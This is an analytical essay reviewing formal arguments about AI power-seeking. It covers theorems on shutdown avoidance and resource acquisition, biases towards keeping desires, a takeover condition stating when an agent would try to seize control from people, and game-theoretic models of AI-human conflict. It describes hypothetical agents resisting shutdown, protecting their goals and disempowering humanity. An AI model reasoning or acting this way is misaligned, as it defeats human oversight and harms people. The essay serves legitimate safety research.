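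Training never reached the states that follow, so it didn't determine how much the agent values them. We can swap the values of any two of these states and get another goal that is equally compatible with training. In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly. Suppose γ is 0.9, shutdown is worth 5, and the agent could stay forever in any of three states worth 0.4 a step. Staying in one of them is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of any of the three, staying there is worth 5 × 10 = 50 and shutdown only 0.4, so the agent carries on. Each goal that favours shutdown can therefore be turned into three that don't, so in any group of goals that differ only by such swaps, at least 3/4 favour carrying on. With n states of this kind, the share is at least n/(n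 + 1).

Krakovna and Kramar's result depends heavily on three of their stated assumptions. The first is that rewards are never negative, so the agent can never want to shut down to avoid something worse. The second is that the agent can't reach anything it saw in training from the new situation. The third is that the agent's goal is drawn at random from all the goals compatible with its training.

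The last assumption fits badly with the paper's own example, the video game CoinRun. Researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Training had left the goal ambiguous, because reaching the coin and reaching the end had always coincided. But the agent applied a simple goal from training to the new states rather than valuing them at random. This supports the worry that a trained system's goal may differ from the intended one, but it doesn't support the figure of n/(n + 1), which requires the agent's values for new states to be unrelated to what it learned before.

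### From staying on to taking resources

Thorstad raises three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. One is that they address the wrong behaviour. A tendency to avoid shutdown matters a great deal if a system is already trying to take control from people, but it doesn't show that a system would try to take control. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is also compatible with almost any aim. For example, an agent that wants to save whales has more power when it is better placed to save them.

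This is correct. The machine with three jobs would stay on to calculate, sort parcels or play chess, and all three can be harmless. Turner and colleagues go further and conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they present this as an extrapolation and acknowledge that they don't formally understand when seeking power in their sense takes it from anyone else. Thorstad, citing Gallow, adds that disempowering people might even close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

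A defender can reply that resisting shutdown is dangerous even in a system that isn't trying to control the world, because people would use the off switch to correct its other mistakes. That is a good reason to care about the result, but it doesn't supply the missing step in the argument.

An older theorem comes closer to filling that gap. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. In the paper, a *cheap lunch* is a course of action that replaces everything it uses and produces something extra, as solar panels eventually do. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, but a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without any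 of that region's resources. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region.

The conclusion still holds if the agent isn't completely indifferent to the region's state, as long as the best and worst states differ by at most Δu in its utility function and the extra resources are worth more than Δu elsewhere. This is why a small penalty for the blackout didn't restrain the pi agent once the operators could no longer stop it.

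Benson-Tilsen and Soares also give an example in which caring about a region doesn't protect it. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1 in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit from 0 to 1. If the agent doesn't care about a region and there are enough zeros elsewhere to flip, it burns every bit in the region, or all but one. If it does care about the region, it burns some bits and turns nearly all the others into 1s. People who lived there and valued a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it either way.

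These results don't depend on counting goals, so objections to the counting don't apply to them. They are also about taking resources, which Thorstad finds missing in the later work. Their weak point is the assumption of a "cheap lunch", meaning that the agent gains more resources than it uses up in taking them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the Earth would be worth stripping, since each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds on average about a hundred million joules in plants and other living matter. They point out that having more energy elsewhere in space wouldn't protect the Earth, because the agent could take both. To conclude that it would leave the Earth alone, we would have to show that taking the Earth's resources would use up more than the agent gained.

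But whether the agent gains by taking a square metre of forest also depends on the resources it would need to overcome the people who live there, which the model doesn't specifically represent. Its agent foresees all the consequences of its actions, and other agents appear only as part of a region that it can predict. The model does imply that the agent will trade with people as long as trade brings in more than force would. So the theorem supports the conditional claim that an agent will take people's resources if it cares little enough about those people and would use few enough of its own resources in doing so. Thorstad's demand for a reason to expect catastrophic pursuit of power is largely a demand for evidence about both conditions.

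### Ten ways of counting sheep

Another of Thorstad's objections is that the same counting can favour harmless behaviour. In this objection, a place called Dreamland replaces Off. Dreamland has many states, and the agent can move freely between them but can never leave. Every state is harmless, and in each the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. For example, if the machine has to choose between a Dreamland with ten states and its three jobs, there are 13 possible final states, and the best is in Dreamland with probability 10/13, or about 77%.

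Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two bad options. They can accept the result, but then the danger has an easy fix, because we could offer AI systems a large Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting as more or less the same and value it accordingly. In that case, the agent's choice depends on its values, and the number of states on each side no longer supports any conclusion about shutdown.

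| Final states without staying on | Final states after staying on | Probability of staying on |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 3 jobs | 3/4 |
| Off | 99 jobs | 99/100 |
| 10 dream states, valued independently | 3 jobs | 3/13 |
| 10 dream states, all valued alike | 3 jobs | 3/4 |

Accepting the first option is less embarrassing than Thorstad suggests, because Dreamland would be a good safety measure if real agents valued states independently and at random. It is useless against the pi agent, since none of Dreamland's states contains any new decimals of pi. But the pi agent's goal wasn't chosen at random, so a defender who gives this answer is no longer relying on the number of goals that favour keeping options open.

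Turner and Tadepalli's work contains a similar reversal. Suppose a player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If its rewards depend on where it ends up, most reward functions favour the ladder, because the player can reach far more places alive than dead. If its rewards depend only on its first move, 80% of reward functions favour a move that leads to death, because four of the five moves do. Turner and Tadepalli accept this, and say that their results are less worrying for systems that are retargetable over actions rather than outcomes.

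The best reply to Dreamland is that some ways of dividing up the world are more sensible than others. A world with land, computers and people in it can vary in more ways that a goal might concern than a sealed simulation can, let alone a machine that is switched off. I therefore expect that more of the goals anyone might build or train into an agent have their best outcome in such a world. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement about which goals are likely, and the theorems can't establish it.

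### What a swap says about training

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so it matters little what it would do if those values were swapped among its possible actions. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady at a crossing, and values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the ways to assign these numbers to the four actions would make a crime the best option. This doesn't mean Thorstad had a 75% chance of growing up to be a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't raise the chance by much.

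The same is true of the machine. Suppose its training gives the highest value to Off 97% of the time and to each of the three jobs 1% of the time. Staying on still wins the vote by 18 to 6, but the machine stays on only 3% of the time. Turner and colleagues essentially conceded this in their original paper. They wrote that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power if we know nothing else about it, but that we do know more, because designers usually try to specify good reward functions.

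Retargetability gives a defender a better answer than the original theorems did. Thorstad asks how easily an agent could have had the rearranged values. If the training method is retargetable, its designers would only have had to rearrange the rewards. If such a method produces an agent that accepts shutdown under some rewards, it produces agents that avoid shutdown under at least as many others. Any safety therefore has to come from the designers' choice of rewards and from what the system learns from them, not from the method itself. This is a useful warning to anyone who expects a sufficiently good training method to produce harmless agents whatever its designers reward, but it doesn't show how often designers will choose badly.

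Thorstad is more optimistic than the argument justifies. According to Thorstad, a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. The agent would probably reach that conclusion, but it might not care, and neither Thorstad's example nor the theorems show whether training would make it care.

Training might also favour staying on more strongly than the count does, because developers build machines to do work and so attach most of the reward to finished work. Suppose a machine gets a reward for each parcel it sorts and nothing for being off. If it learns to want what the reward measures, it will certainly stay on, whereas the count gave only 3/4. This is the same as Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, and it requires no theorem about swaps. Developers can also reward the machine for shutting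 down when asked, and what it does then depends on how large the two rewards are and what it learns from them.

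## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown?

Even if we know nothing about an agent's goals except that it is good at achieving them, we can draw goals at random, work out what it would choose for each, and see which choices come up most often. Turner and colleagues did something similar by rearranging rewards. But Tarsney points out that theorems like theirs assume an agent that adds up rewards step by step, and that Benson-Tilsen and Soares also assume particular rules for how resources grow. Tarsney and Gallow instead use standard decision theory, in which the agent maximises expected utility and may have any utility function over outcomes. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence is mostly false, while Tarsney finds an element of truth in it.

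### Even odds between any two acts

Gallow's agent assigns a value to every possible world, meaning a complete way that things might turn out. We don't know these values, so Gallow treats each one as a random draw and makes three assumptions:

- The average value is the same for every world.
- A value is as likely to be above the average by a given amount as below it by that amount.
- Learning how much the agent values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values the others.

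A world includes everything that happens, including which act the agent chose, so Gallow thinks that in real decisions two different acts never lead to the same world. We shouldn't rule out in advance that an agent calculating pi might prefer to continue its work rather than stop to use people's atoms for something else.

Under these assumptions, a random agent making a one-off choice between any two acts is equally likely to prefer either. For any set of values that makes the agent prefer the first act, there is an equally likely set that makes it prefer the second. The second set is found by reflecting every value about the average, so that a world 3 units above it becomes a world 3 units below. The result holds even if one act is seizing the world's power stations and the other is dancing.

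Even if the two acts in every pair are equally likely to be the better one, the acts on a longer list can have different chances of being the best. Gallow gives an example with three acts, which the agent chooses with probabilities of about 29%, 33% and 38%. The differences come from how much each act leaves to chance.

### Leaving less to chance

Suppose the values all follow the same bell curve. If an act has a certain outcome, its expected utility is a single draw. If it has many possible outcomes, its expected utility is an average of many draws, in which high and low values partly cancel out. It therefore tends to be middling, and a middling act is rarely the best (or the worst). Gallow measures the effect with this formula, where σ is the standard deviation of a single value and the p's are the probabilities of the act's possible outcomes:

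standard deviation of the act's expected utility = σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The table applies it to a choice between three acts, with σ equal to 1.

| Possible outcomes of the act | Standard deviation | Chance that the act is best |
|---|---|---|
| One, certain | 1 | 39% |
| Two, equally likely | 0.71 | 34% |
| Ten, equally likely | 0.32 | 27% |

The acts differ greatly in how predictable they are, but the agent's choice remains hard to predict. Gallow proves that with three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, whatever its consequences. Any given act has a 50% chance of being better than the first alternative. If it is, its value is probably high, so it has at least a 50% chance of being better than the second as well. Its chance of being better than both is therefore at least ½ × ½, or 25%. Since the other two acts also have at least a 25% chance each, no act can have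 more than a 50% chance. With n acts, the minimum for each is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

Gallow doubts that this bias favours the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may find it harder to foresee its own later choices. If the agent is novel and disruptive, its survival may make the future less predictable. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them could depend on how they responded at every stage. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow stressed that a "bias" towards an option is only a probability above 1/n, where n is the number of options. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to choose it.

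These probabilities offer limited reassurance because they depend on how we list the agent's options. If eliminating humanity were one of three acts, its minimum probability of 25% would be alarming. If it were one of 20, the minimum would be about one in half a million. And if hundreds of plans involved eliminating humanity, each could be very unlikely even though the agent was quite likely to choose one of them.

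### Keeping desires and keeping choices open

The second bias Gallow describes is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent will soon choose between two prizes, a and b, but can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. If it cares only about which prize it gets, then half the time it prefers b and refuses the change. The other half of the time it prefers a and has no reason to refuse or accept. If it tosses a coin in those cases, it keeps its desires 75% of the time overall.

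If the agent also cares about whether its desires change, it compares three worlds: keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If the values of these worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, each is best a third of the time, so the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3. Gallow expects this bias toward keeping desires to appear in many decisions, but not all. For example, an agent that wants only to press a button will press it even if doing so changes what it wants.

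The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one. Each day it can take that day's prize or wait, but it must take the tenth if it has turned down the others. Gallow considers two ways of deciding. A *resolute* agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. Nine of the ten plans begin by waiting, so it waits on the first day with probability 90%. A *sophisticated* agent bases its current choice on a prediction of its later ones. It compares the first prize with the best of the other nine, so it also waits with probability 90%. The two methods can give different probabilities in other decisions.

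An agent can be biased towards having later choices without being biased towards staying alive. Gallow shows this with a game of Russian roulette in which the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Suppose it can play up to five rounds. It then has six plans, from playing no rounds to playing all five, and five of them begin by playing. A resolute agent that is equally likely to adopt any plan plays the first round with probability 5/6. Its overall chance of dying is about 33%, although it could have survived for certain by taking the safe option at the start.

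But the 83% depends on treating "alive after no rounds" and "alive after five rounds" as unrelated outcomes. An agent that cared only about whether it ended up alive would take the safe option at once if it wanted to live and keep playing if it wanted to die, and a random agent is equally likely to want either. So the example has the weakness Thorstad exploited with Dreamland, where the result depended on counting nearly identical states separately. It also gives the agent nothing to do after the game, whereas agents are usually expected to protect themselves because they have something left to do.

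### Whole plans and first steps

A more serious objection is that an agent's first step can be predictable even if any two of its complete plans are equally likely. If an agent is equally likely to follow any of 1,000 plans, and 900 of them begin by improving its technology, there is a 90% chance that it will begin that way. A reader raised this objection in the comments on Gallow's 2023 draft, and argued that instrumental convergence is a claim about the first step. Gallow accepts that having more plans of this kind makes them more likely as a group, but thinks each one may be less likely because it leaves more to chance. He doesn't know which effect would be larger.

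The reader suggested a case without either effect, in which a tool makes every later action more powerful but doesn't increase the number of actions. For example, suppose an agent has ten turns to move a marker along a line, starting from 0. Each turn, it can move the marker one place in either direction or leave it alone. Or it can spend the first turn building a tool, then move the marker ten places at a time for the other nine turns. It can reach 21 positions without the tool (every position from −10 to 10) and 19 with it (the multiples of 10 from −90 to 90).

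If the agent cares only about the marker's final position and its values for different positions are independent, the tool doesn't matter much. The best position it can reach requires building the tool in 43% of cases, requires not building it in 49%, and can be reached either way in the rest. But if the agent has a favourite position between −90 and 90 and wants the marker as close to it as possible, building the tool gets the marker closer for 150 of the 181 possible favourites, or 83%.

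Another comment on the draft criticised the assumption of independence directly, because an agent will usually value similar worlds similarly. Gallow's even odds between two acts don't need independence, as long as reflected values remain just as likely as the originals, but the 25% minimum does. If a compromise's value is always close to halfway between the values of two extremes, it will almost never be the best of the three, even though it has even odds of beating each extreme. Dropping independence made the tool more attractive but removed the bias towards playing Russian roulette, so it doesn't consistently favour one side of the debate.

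### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney asks instead which of two branches of a decision tree an agent will take. Each strategy available in a branch gives the agent a lottery over final outcomes. The agent can also choose between strategies at random, so mixtures of these lotteries are available too. An agent has more power in the branch that offers it a larger set of lotteries.

Tarsney assumes less about the agent's goals than Gallow does. Swapping utilities between outcomes must leave a utility function just as likely as before. The random draw must also give every region of the space of possible utility functions some chance, and the probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes must be zero. The utilities needn't be independent or follow any particular curve. A type of power counts as a convergent instrumental goal only if agents favour it under every distribution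 that meets these conditions, and Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence:

- *Weak:* a random agent is at least as likely to take the more powerful branch as the other one.
- *Strict:* it is more likely to take the more powerful branch.
- *Absolute:* it takes the more powerful branch with probability 1.

"Larger" can mean several things, and Tarsney considers four.

| Relation | What makes the first branch more powerful | Strength of convergence |
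|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the second offers, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | It also lets the agent improve on each of those lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | It would include the second branch's lotteries if we swapped some outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | After such a swap, it would extend beyond them in every direction | Strict |

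In the proof for inclusion, no agent strictly prefers the second branch, because the first offers everything the second does. For any lottery found only in the first branch, some utility function ranks it above everything in the second. The second branch's lotteries form a shape without dents, so a flat surface can separate that shape from any point outside it, and the direction perpendicular to the surface, toward the extra lottery, gives the utility function. Small changes to this function don't reverse the preference, so a random agent has some chance of strictly preferring the first branch. If it is indifferent it tosses a coin, so overall it takes the first branch more than half the time.

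Suppose the first branch lets the agent have A, B or C, and the second lets it have only A or B. If C is its favourite, which happens a third of the time, it takes the first branch. Otherwise, both branches offer its favourite, so it tosses a coin. Its chance of taking the first branch is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

When interiority holds, we can predict which branch an agent will prefer without knowing its goals, unless it is indifferent between all the outcomes. Suppose the second branch gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, and the first lets the agent start from those probabilities and shift up to ten percentage points from any outcome to any other. An agent that prefers one outcome to another can then do better in the first branch by shifting probability towards the one it prefers. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might give this kind of advantage, though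 assuming that they help with every possible goal is a large idealisation.

Under permuted inclusion, a branch can offer more lotteries without more agents choosing it. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes one, two and three the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes one and two turns the upper lottery into the first lower one, so the lower branch includes a permuted copy of the upper branch. But only the half of agents who prefer outcome two to outcome one go down. The more extreme second lottery benefits only agents who would have gone down without it.

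Gallow had dismissed a similar definition of power because it makes the usefulness of power trivial. Power is useful to an agent that can get it without giving anything up, but so are birthday candles. Tarsney has a good answer, which is that agents will take risks to get power of the second kind. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.5 in the weaker branch and 0.6 in the stronger one, and trying to reach the stronger one has some chance of ending in an outcome worth 0. The agent will try if that chance is less than 1 in 6. Every agent that isn't completely indifferent will accept some risk for power of this kind, though how much depends on its goals.

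The definitions also cover more familiar instrumental goals, such as survival and gathering information. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available. If the agent could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power as destruction. Similarly, free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. This is closely related to the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected utility maximiser.

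### Two branches that nobody can rank

In most decisions, each option rules out something that another would allow, and the four relations may then rank neither above the other. Tarsney proves that no better definition of power could fill all the gaps. With three possible outcomes, the proof uses these two branches:

- In branch one, the agent removes one outcome, and each of the other two then has a probability of 1/2.
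- In branch two, the agent raises the probability of one outcome to 3/5, and each of the other two has a probability of 1/5.

The table shows the best expected utility that two agents can get in each branch.

| Utilities of the three outcomes | Branch one | Branch two |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The agent in the first row is easy to please. It wants only to avoid one bad outcome, so it prefers the power to remove an outcome. The agent in the second row is hard to please and prefers the power to promote its one good outcome. A random agent will almost certainly take branch one if nearly all the agents we might draw are easy to please, and branch two if nearly all are hard to please. Both distributions can satisfy Tarsney's conditions, so neither branch is more powerful in a sense that predicts agents' choices under every distribution.

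Tarsney mentions one natural way to measure power in each branch. We find the highest probability the agent could give each set of outcomes, then average those probabilities. Branch one scores 0.69 and branch two scores 0.65, but the agent that is hard to please still chooses branch two.

We can get a definite prediction by assuming more about the agent's goals. On a scale where the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the agent prefers branch one if the middle outcome is worth more than 1/3. If the three utilities, before rescaling, are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent prefers branch one with probability 2/3. But not knowing an agent's goals doesn't require us to assume that distribution.

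### Agents that care about their own acts

Tarsney and Gallow disagree about survival because they describe outcomes differently. In Tarsney's model, different acts can lead to the same final outcome. If an agent could stay on and leave the world exactly as it would have been after shutdown, staying on offers everything that shutdown does. In Gallow's model, these are different outcomes because in one of them the agent chose to shut down, and the agent may care a lot about that difference.

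The outcomes of different acts never overlap in Gallow's model, so one branch's lotteries can't include another's. Of Tarsney's relations, only permuted inclusion can still hold, and it guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely as not to choose the more powerful branch. In the example of changing desires, the agent kept its desires 75% of the time when it cared only about the prize, and 67% of the time when it also cared about how it got the prize. If its feelings about the acts themselves outweighed everything else, the figure would fall to 50%.

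Tarsney accepts that no goal would be absolutely convergent if agents could have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power. But if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it. These possibilities might cancel out, leaving agents more likely than not to favour power overall. Tarsney leaves the full argument for another paper.

Gallow's pi agent might keep calculating because an interruption would leave it with fewer decimals, which is a simpler reason than a dislike of interruptions. Tarsney's model can represent this loss too, since an outcome with fewer decimals is a different outcome. Taking power would then rule out the outcome in which the agent never stopped calculating, and inclusion would no longer hold. Tarsney says that real agents will rarely, if ever, face options ranked by inclusion or interiority. He and Gallow therefore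 disagree less about real decisions than their conclusions suggest. Tarsney thinks the idealised cases are a useful approximation, while Gallow thinks they leave out something that could change the agent's choice.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney's results are most informative about agents that could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery over outcomes, so no agent in Tarsney's model can do better without it. Such an agent can both prevent its worst outcome and guarantee its best, so the problem of comparing different kinds of power disappears. Absolute power is probably impossible, but Tarsney shows that an agent's preferences change gradually as its control improves, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

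But not every agent would give anything up to gain power. Suppose the two agents in the last table could try to gain absolute power and would get a utility of 0 if they failed. The agent that is hard to please can get at most 3/5 from the two branches, so it will try if its chance of success is above 60%. The agent that is easy to please already gets 1 from branch one, so it has nothing to gain. It would refuse even an attempt that was certain to succeed if success gave it only 99% control.

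Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most expected utility maximisers unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to give up or risk a great deal to get it. These exceptions could cover many agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power, and seeking more is risky and may mean giving up a quiet life. In such a world, we could predict fairly little about what an agent will do from knowing that power is a convergent instrumental goal.

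Tarsney also points out that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow's even odds therefore aren't reassuring in themselves, especially if the agent has only a few options and one of them is catastrophic. Tarsney would most like to know how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. Calculating that requires a well-motivated distribution of goals, which neither paper provides.

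When readers objected to his distribution of goals, Gallow asked which one they would use instead. One commenter answered that the only non-arbitrary choice is the distribution that training produces. Thorstad similarly argues that predicting an agent's behaviour requires assumptions about its architecture, its capacity to learn and the environment in which it was trained.

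## When would an agent take power at people's expense?

An agent can seek power without seeking enough of it to disempower anyone. The risk argument depends on the claim that some agents would disempower humanity, which Thorstad calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. Such agents must be willing to cause enormous harm to other people, and a slight misalignment wouldn't make them willing. For example, a system that put a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

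Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough for an agent to take power at people's expense. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent gives people's disempowerment far less weight than it should. In *rapid swamping*, an agent values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering people. The pi agent is an example of catastrophic underweighting because it gives people no weight. If its designers added a penalty of a billion units for disempowering humanity, rapid swamping would occur once the agent could gain two billion units by taking control.

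Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys themselves, and collected them while ignoring the chests. But Thorstad thinks no known example is nearly as severe as the argument requires, and expects such errors to become rarer as systems train in a wider range of situations. That may be true of errors in the goal, but the harm also depends on what the agent stands to gain. For example, the penalty for a blackout restrained the pi agent only while the operators could still stop it.

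### The takeover condition

Suppose an agent can either cooperate with people or try to take control from them. Its utility is c if it cooperates, w if it tries and succeeds, and f if it tries and fails. If p is its chance of success, an attempt has an expected utility of pw + (1 − p)f. An expected utility maximiser will make the attempt if this is greater than c. As long as the agent prefers success to failure, that means it will try when:

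p > (c − f)/(w − f)

If cooperation is at least as good for the agent as success, the right-hand side is 1 or more and the agent never tries. If cooperation is no better than failure, the right-hand side is 0 or less, so the agent tries however small its chance of success.

Suppose an agent gets one unit of resources if it cooperates, a million if it tries to take power and succeeds, and none if it tries and fails. The table shows how likely success must be for the agent to prefer trying, under three utility functions.

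| Utility of R units | Cooperation (c) | Success (w) | Failure (f) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | above 1 in 1,000,000 |
| √R | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | above 1 in 1,000 |
| 19R/(19R + 1) | 0.95 | almost 1 | 0 | above 95% |

All three agents want more resources and have the same opportunities. The first values every unit of resources equally, so it would gamble everything on a two-in-a-million chance of success. The third gets 95% of its maximum possible utility from its first unit, so it cooperates unless success is nearly certain.

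So far, none of these agents cares about people. Suppose each also loses some utility if people lose control, which lowers w. A loss of 0.04 raises the third agent's threshold from 95% to about 99%, and with a loss of 0.05 or more it would never try. The first agent would need a loss of at least 999,999 before it would never try, and a loss of 500,000 would raise its threshold only to two in a million. A little concern for people is therefore enough to stop an agent that is easily satisfied, but an agent with an open-ended goal can care about people a great deal and still be dangerous.

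The utility of cooperation includes the value of being able to try to take power later. An agent whose chance of success is 50% this year and will be 99% next year may do better by waiting, so its good behaviour this year is weak evidence about what it will do next year.

Much of the debate about takeover concerns the four quantities in this condition. Greater capability raises an agent's chance of success. Trade and legal rights can make cooperation worth more, and deterrence can make failure worse.

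### Is taking control worth the trouble?

Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that whether taking over the world best serves a goal depends on how much it would help and how hard it would be. Control of the universe might help Grace find romance but, like Gallow's billion dollars, it would take far more effort to get than it was worth. She accepts that an AI system might find takeover easier than a person would, but asks whether it would be so much easier that takeover went from "laughably unhelpful" to "obviously always the best move".

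Grace gives several reasons why an agent might not take power at people's expense. Some goals are easy to satisfy, and others must be achieved soon. For example, a player who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no time to gather resources that would improve its play. Grace also imagines AI systems that try to maximise Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. People end up buying too much from Amazon, but killing everyone is never the systems' best strategy, because they need people to buy things.

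Lawful means often serve a goal better than force does. People want food, housing and money, and they usually get them by working and trading. They do this even though they don't all share one another's goals. If they did, society would hardly need criminal law. The law lets them get much of what they want without the losses that fighting would bring. Institutions could also adapt as AI systems become more capable, just as they might adapt to a gradual increase in human intelligence.

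This is a good reason not to assume that a misaligned agent will turn to crime. But the law restrains people partly because no individual can overpower everyone else, and a superintelligent agent might be able to. Greater capability also makes lawful work more rewarding, but this affects the agents in the table very differently. If cooperating earned the first agent two units instead of one, its threshold would rise only to two in a million, while the third agent's would rise from 95% to about 97%.

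Grace also doubts that intelligence would raise the chance of success as much as people expect. Human power comes largely from knowledge and tools that societies have built up over generations, so a genius in the Stone Age had far less power than an average person has today. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the exceptionally brilliant John von Neumann worked on it. An agent somewhat more intelligent than one person therefore shouldn't expect to outdo a whole society, particularly when its opponents have their own AI tools. The argument is much weaker for a large population of agents that share what they learn. Grace says that AI systems with as much combined ability as a million human civilisations could probably take over.

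Her last objection is that the same reasoning would make corporations an existential threat. They pursue goals that differ from most people's, they seek power, and they can do things no individual can, yet the problems they cause have remained manageable. The takeover condition suggests two reasons for this. A corporation has almost no chance of taking over the world, because it depends on employees who would refuse to help, and it can do very well within the law. An AI system that didn't need human employees couldn't be stopped by their refusal, and at present it also lacks the legal rights that let corporations do well within the law.

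### Trade, rights and mistrust

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that giving AI systems rights would make people safer. Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. The developer can take everything the system earns and has a strong incentive to replace it with one whose goals are closer to the developer's. If the system expects to be deleted whether it cooperates or revolts and fails, then its payoff from cooperating, c, equals its payoff from a failed revolt, f, and any chance of success is enough reason to revolt. Threats of punishment don't deter it, because it already expects deletion either way.

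Salib and Goldstein focus on systems of moderate power, which have some chance of defeating people but would take a serious risk by trying. They model the conflict as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is people's.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
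| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The payoffs already include the losses and risks of fighting. Whatever the other side does, each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each by not attacking. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A legal right not to be deleted or reprogrammed might prevent war, but only with certain payoffs. In one version of the game, people still make the AI work for them but have to treat it better, so it gets 1,500 from obeying and they get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting a war worth 1,000 to it. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to share with an obedient AI. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving it alone, so no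 split would satisfy both. The AI might also doubt that people would keep their promise, since they could gain by breaking it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time, and both sides gain from each one. If every trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, which is more than either would gain from a surprise attack.

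This calculation gives the last trade as much weight as the first. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later trades would generally increase the number needed. But with enough discounting, no number of trades would be enough. If each trade counts for γ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is above 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. A risk of betrayal has the same effect. If people might attack after any trade and prevent the AI from gaining anything further, trading is worth more than attacking only if the chance of this after each trade is below about 0.06%.

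Trust matters even if the series of trades is valuable, because attacking is still the best response to someone who is about to attack. Suppose the whole series is worth 6,000 to the AI, and it thinks people will keep the peace with probability q. It expects 6,000q from trading and 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q) from attacking, so it will trade if q is above 50%. That threshold would fall to about 17% if trade were worth 10,000 and rise to 99.9% if trade were worth 5,001. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the AI rights would help with trust too, by showing it that people intend to cooperate.

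Some evidence suggests that trade prevents wars between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a survey of the research in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, cites evidence that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, but that trade with many countries could make it more likely, because each country then depended less on any one partner. An AI system that could trade with other AI systems might similarly have less need to stay on good terms with people.

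### Why two sides might fight anyway

War destroys things that both sides could have used, so both would usually prefer some peaceful division. Suppose a war between people and an AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and the AI has a 70% chance of winning the rest. If both sides value resources in proportion to their amount, the AI expects 0.7 × 80% = 56% from fighting and people expect 24%. Any settlement that gives the AI between 56% and 76% is better for both than war.

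An AI agent and people may fail to reach a deal if they disagree about who would win a conflict. If a conflict would destroy 20% of what is at stake and each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 56%, and no split can satisfy both. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AI systems partly because such rights would make it harder for people to judge what the systems could do.

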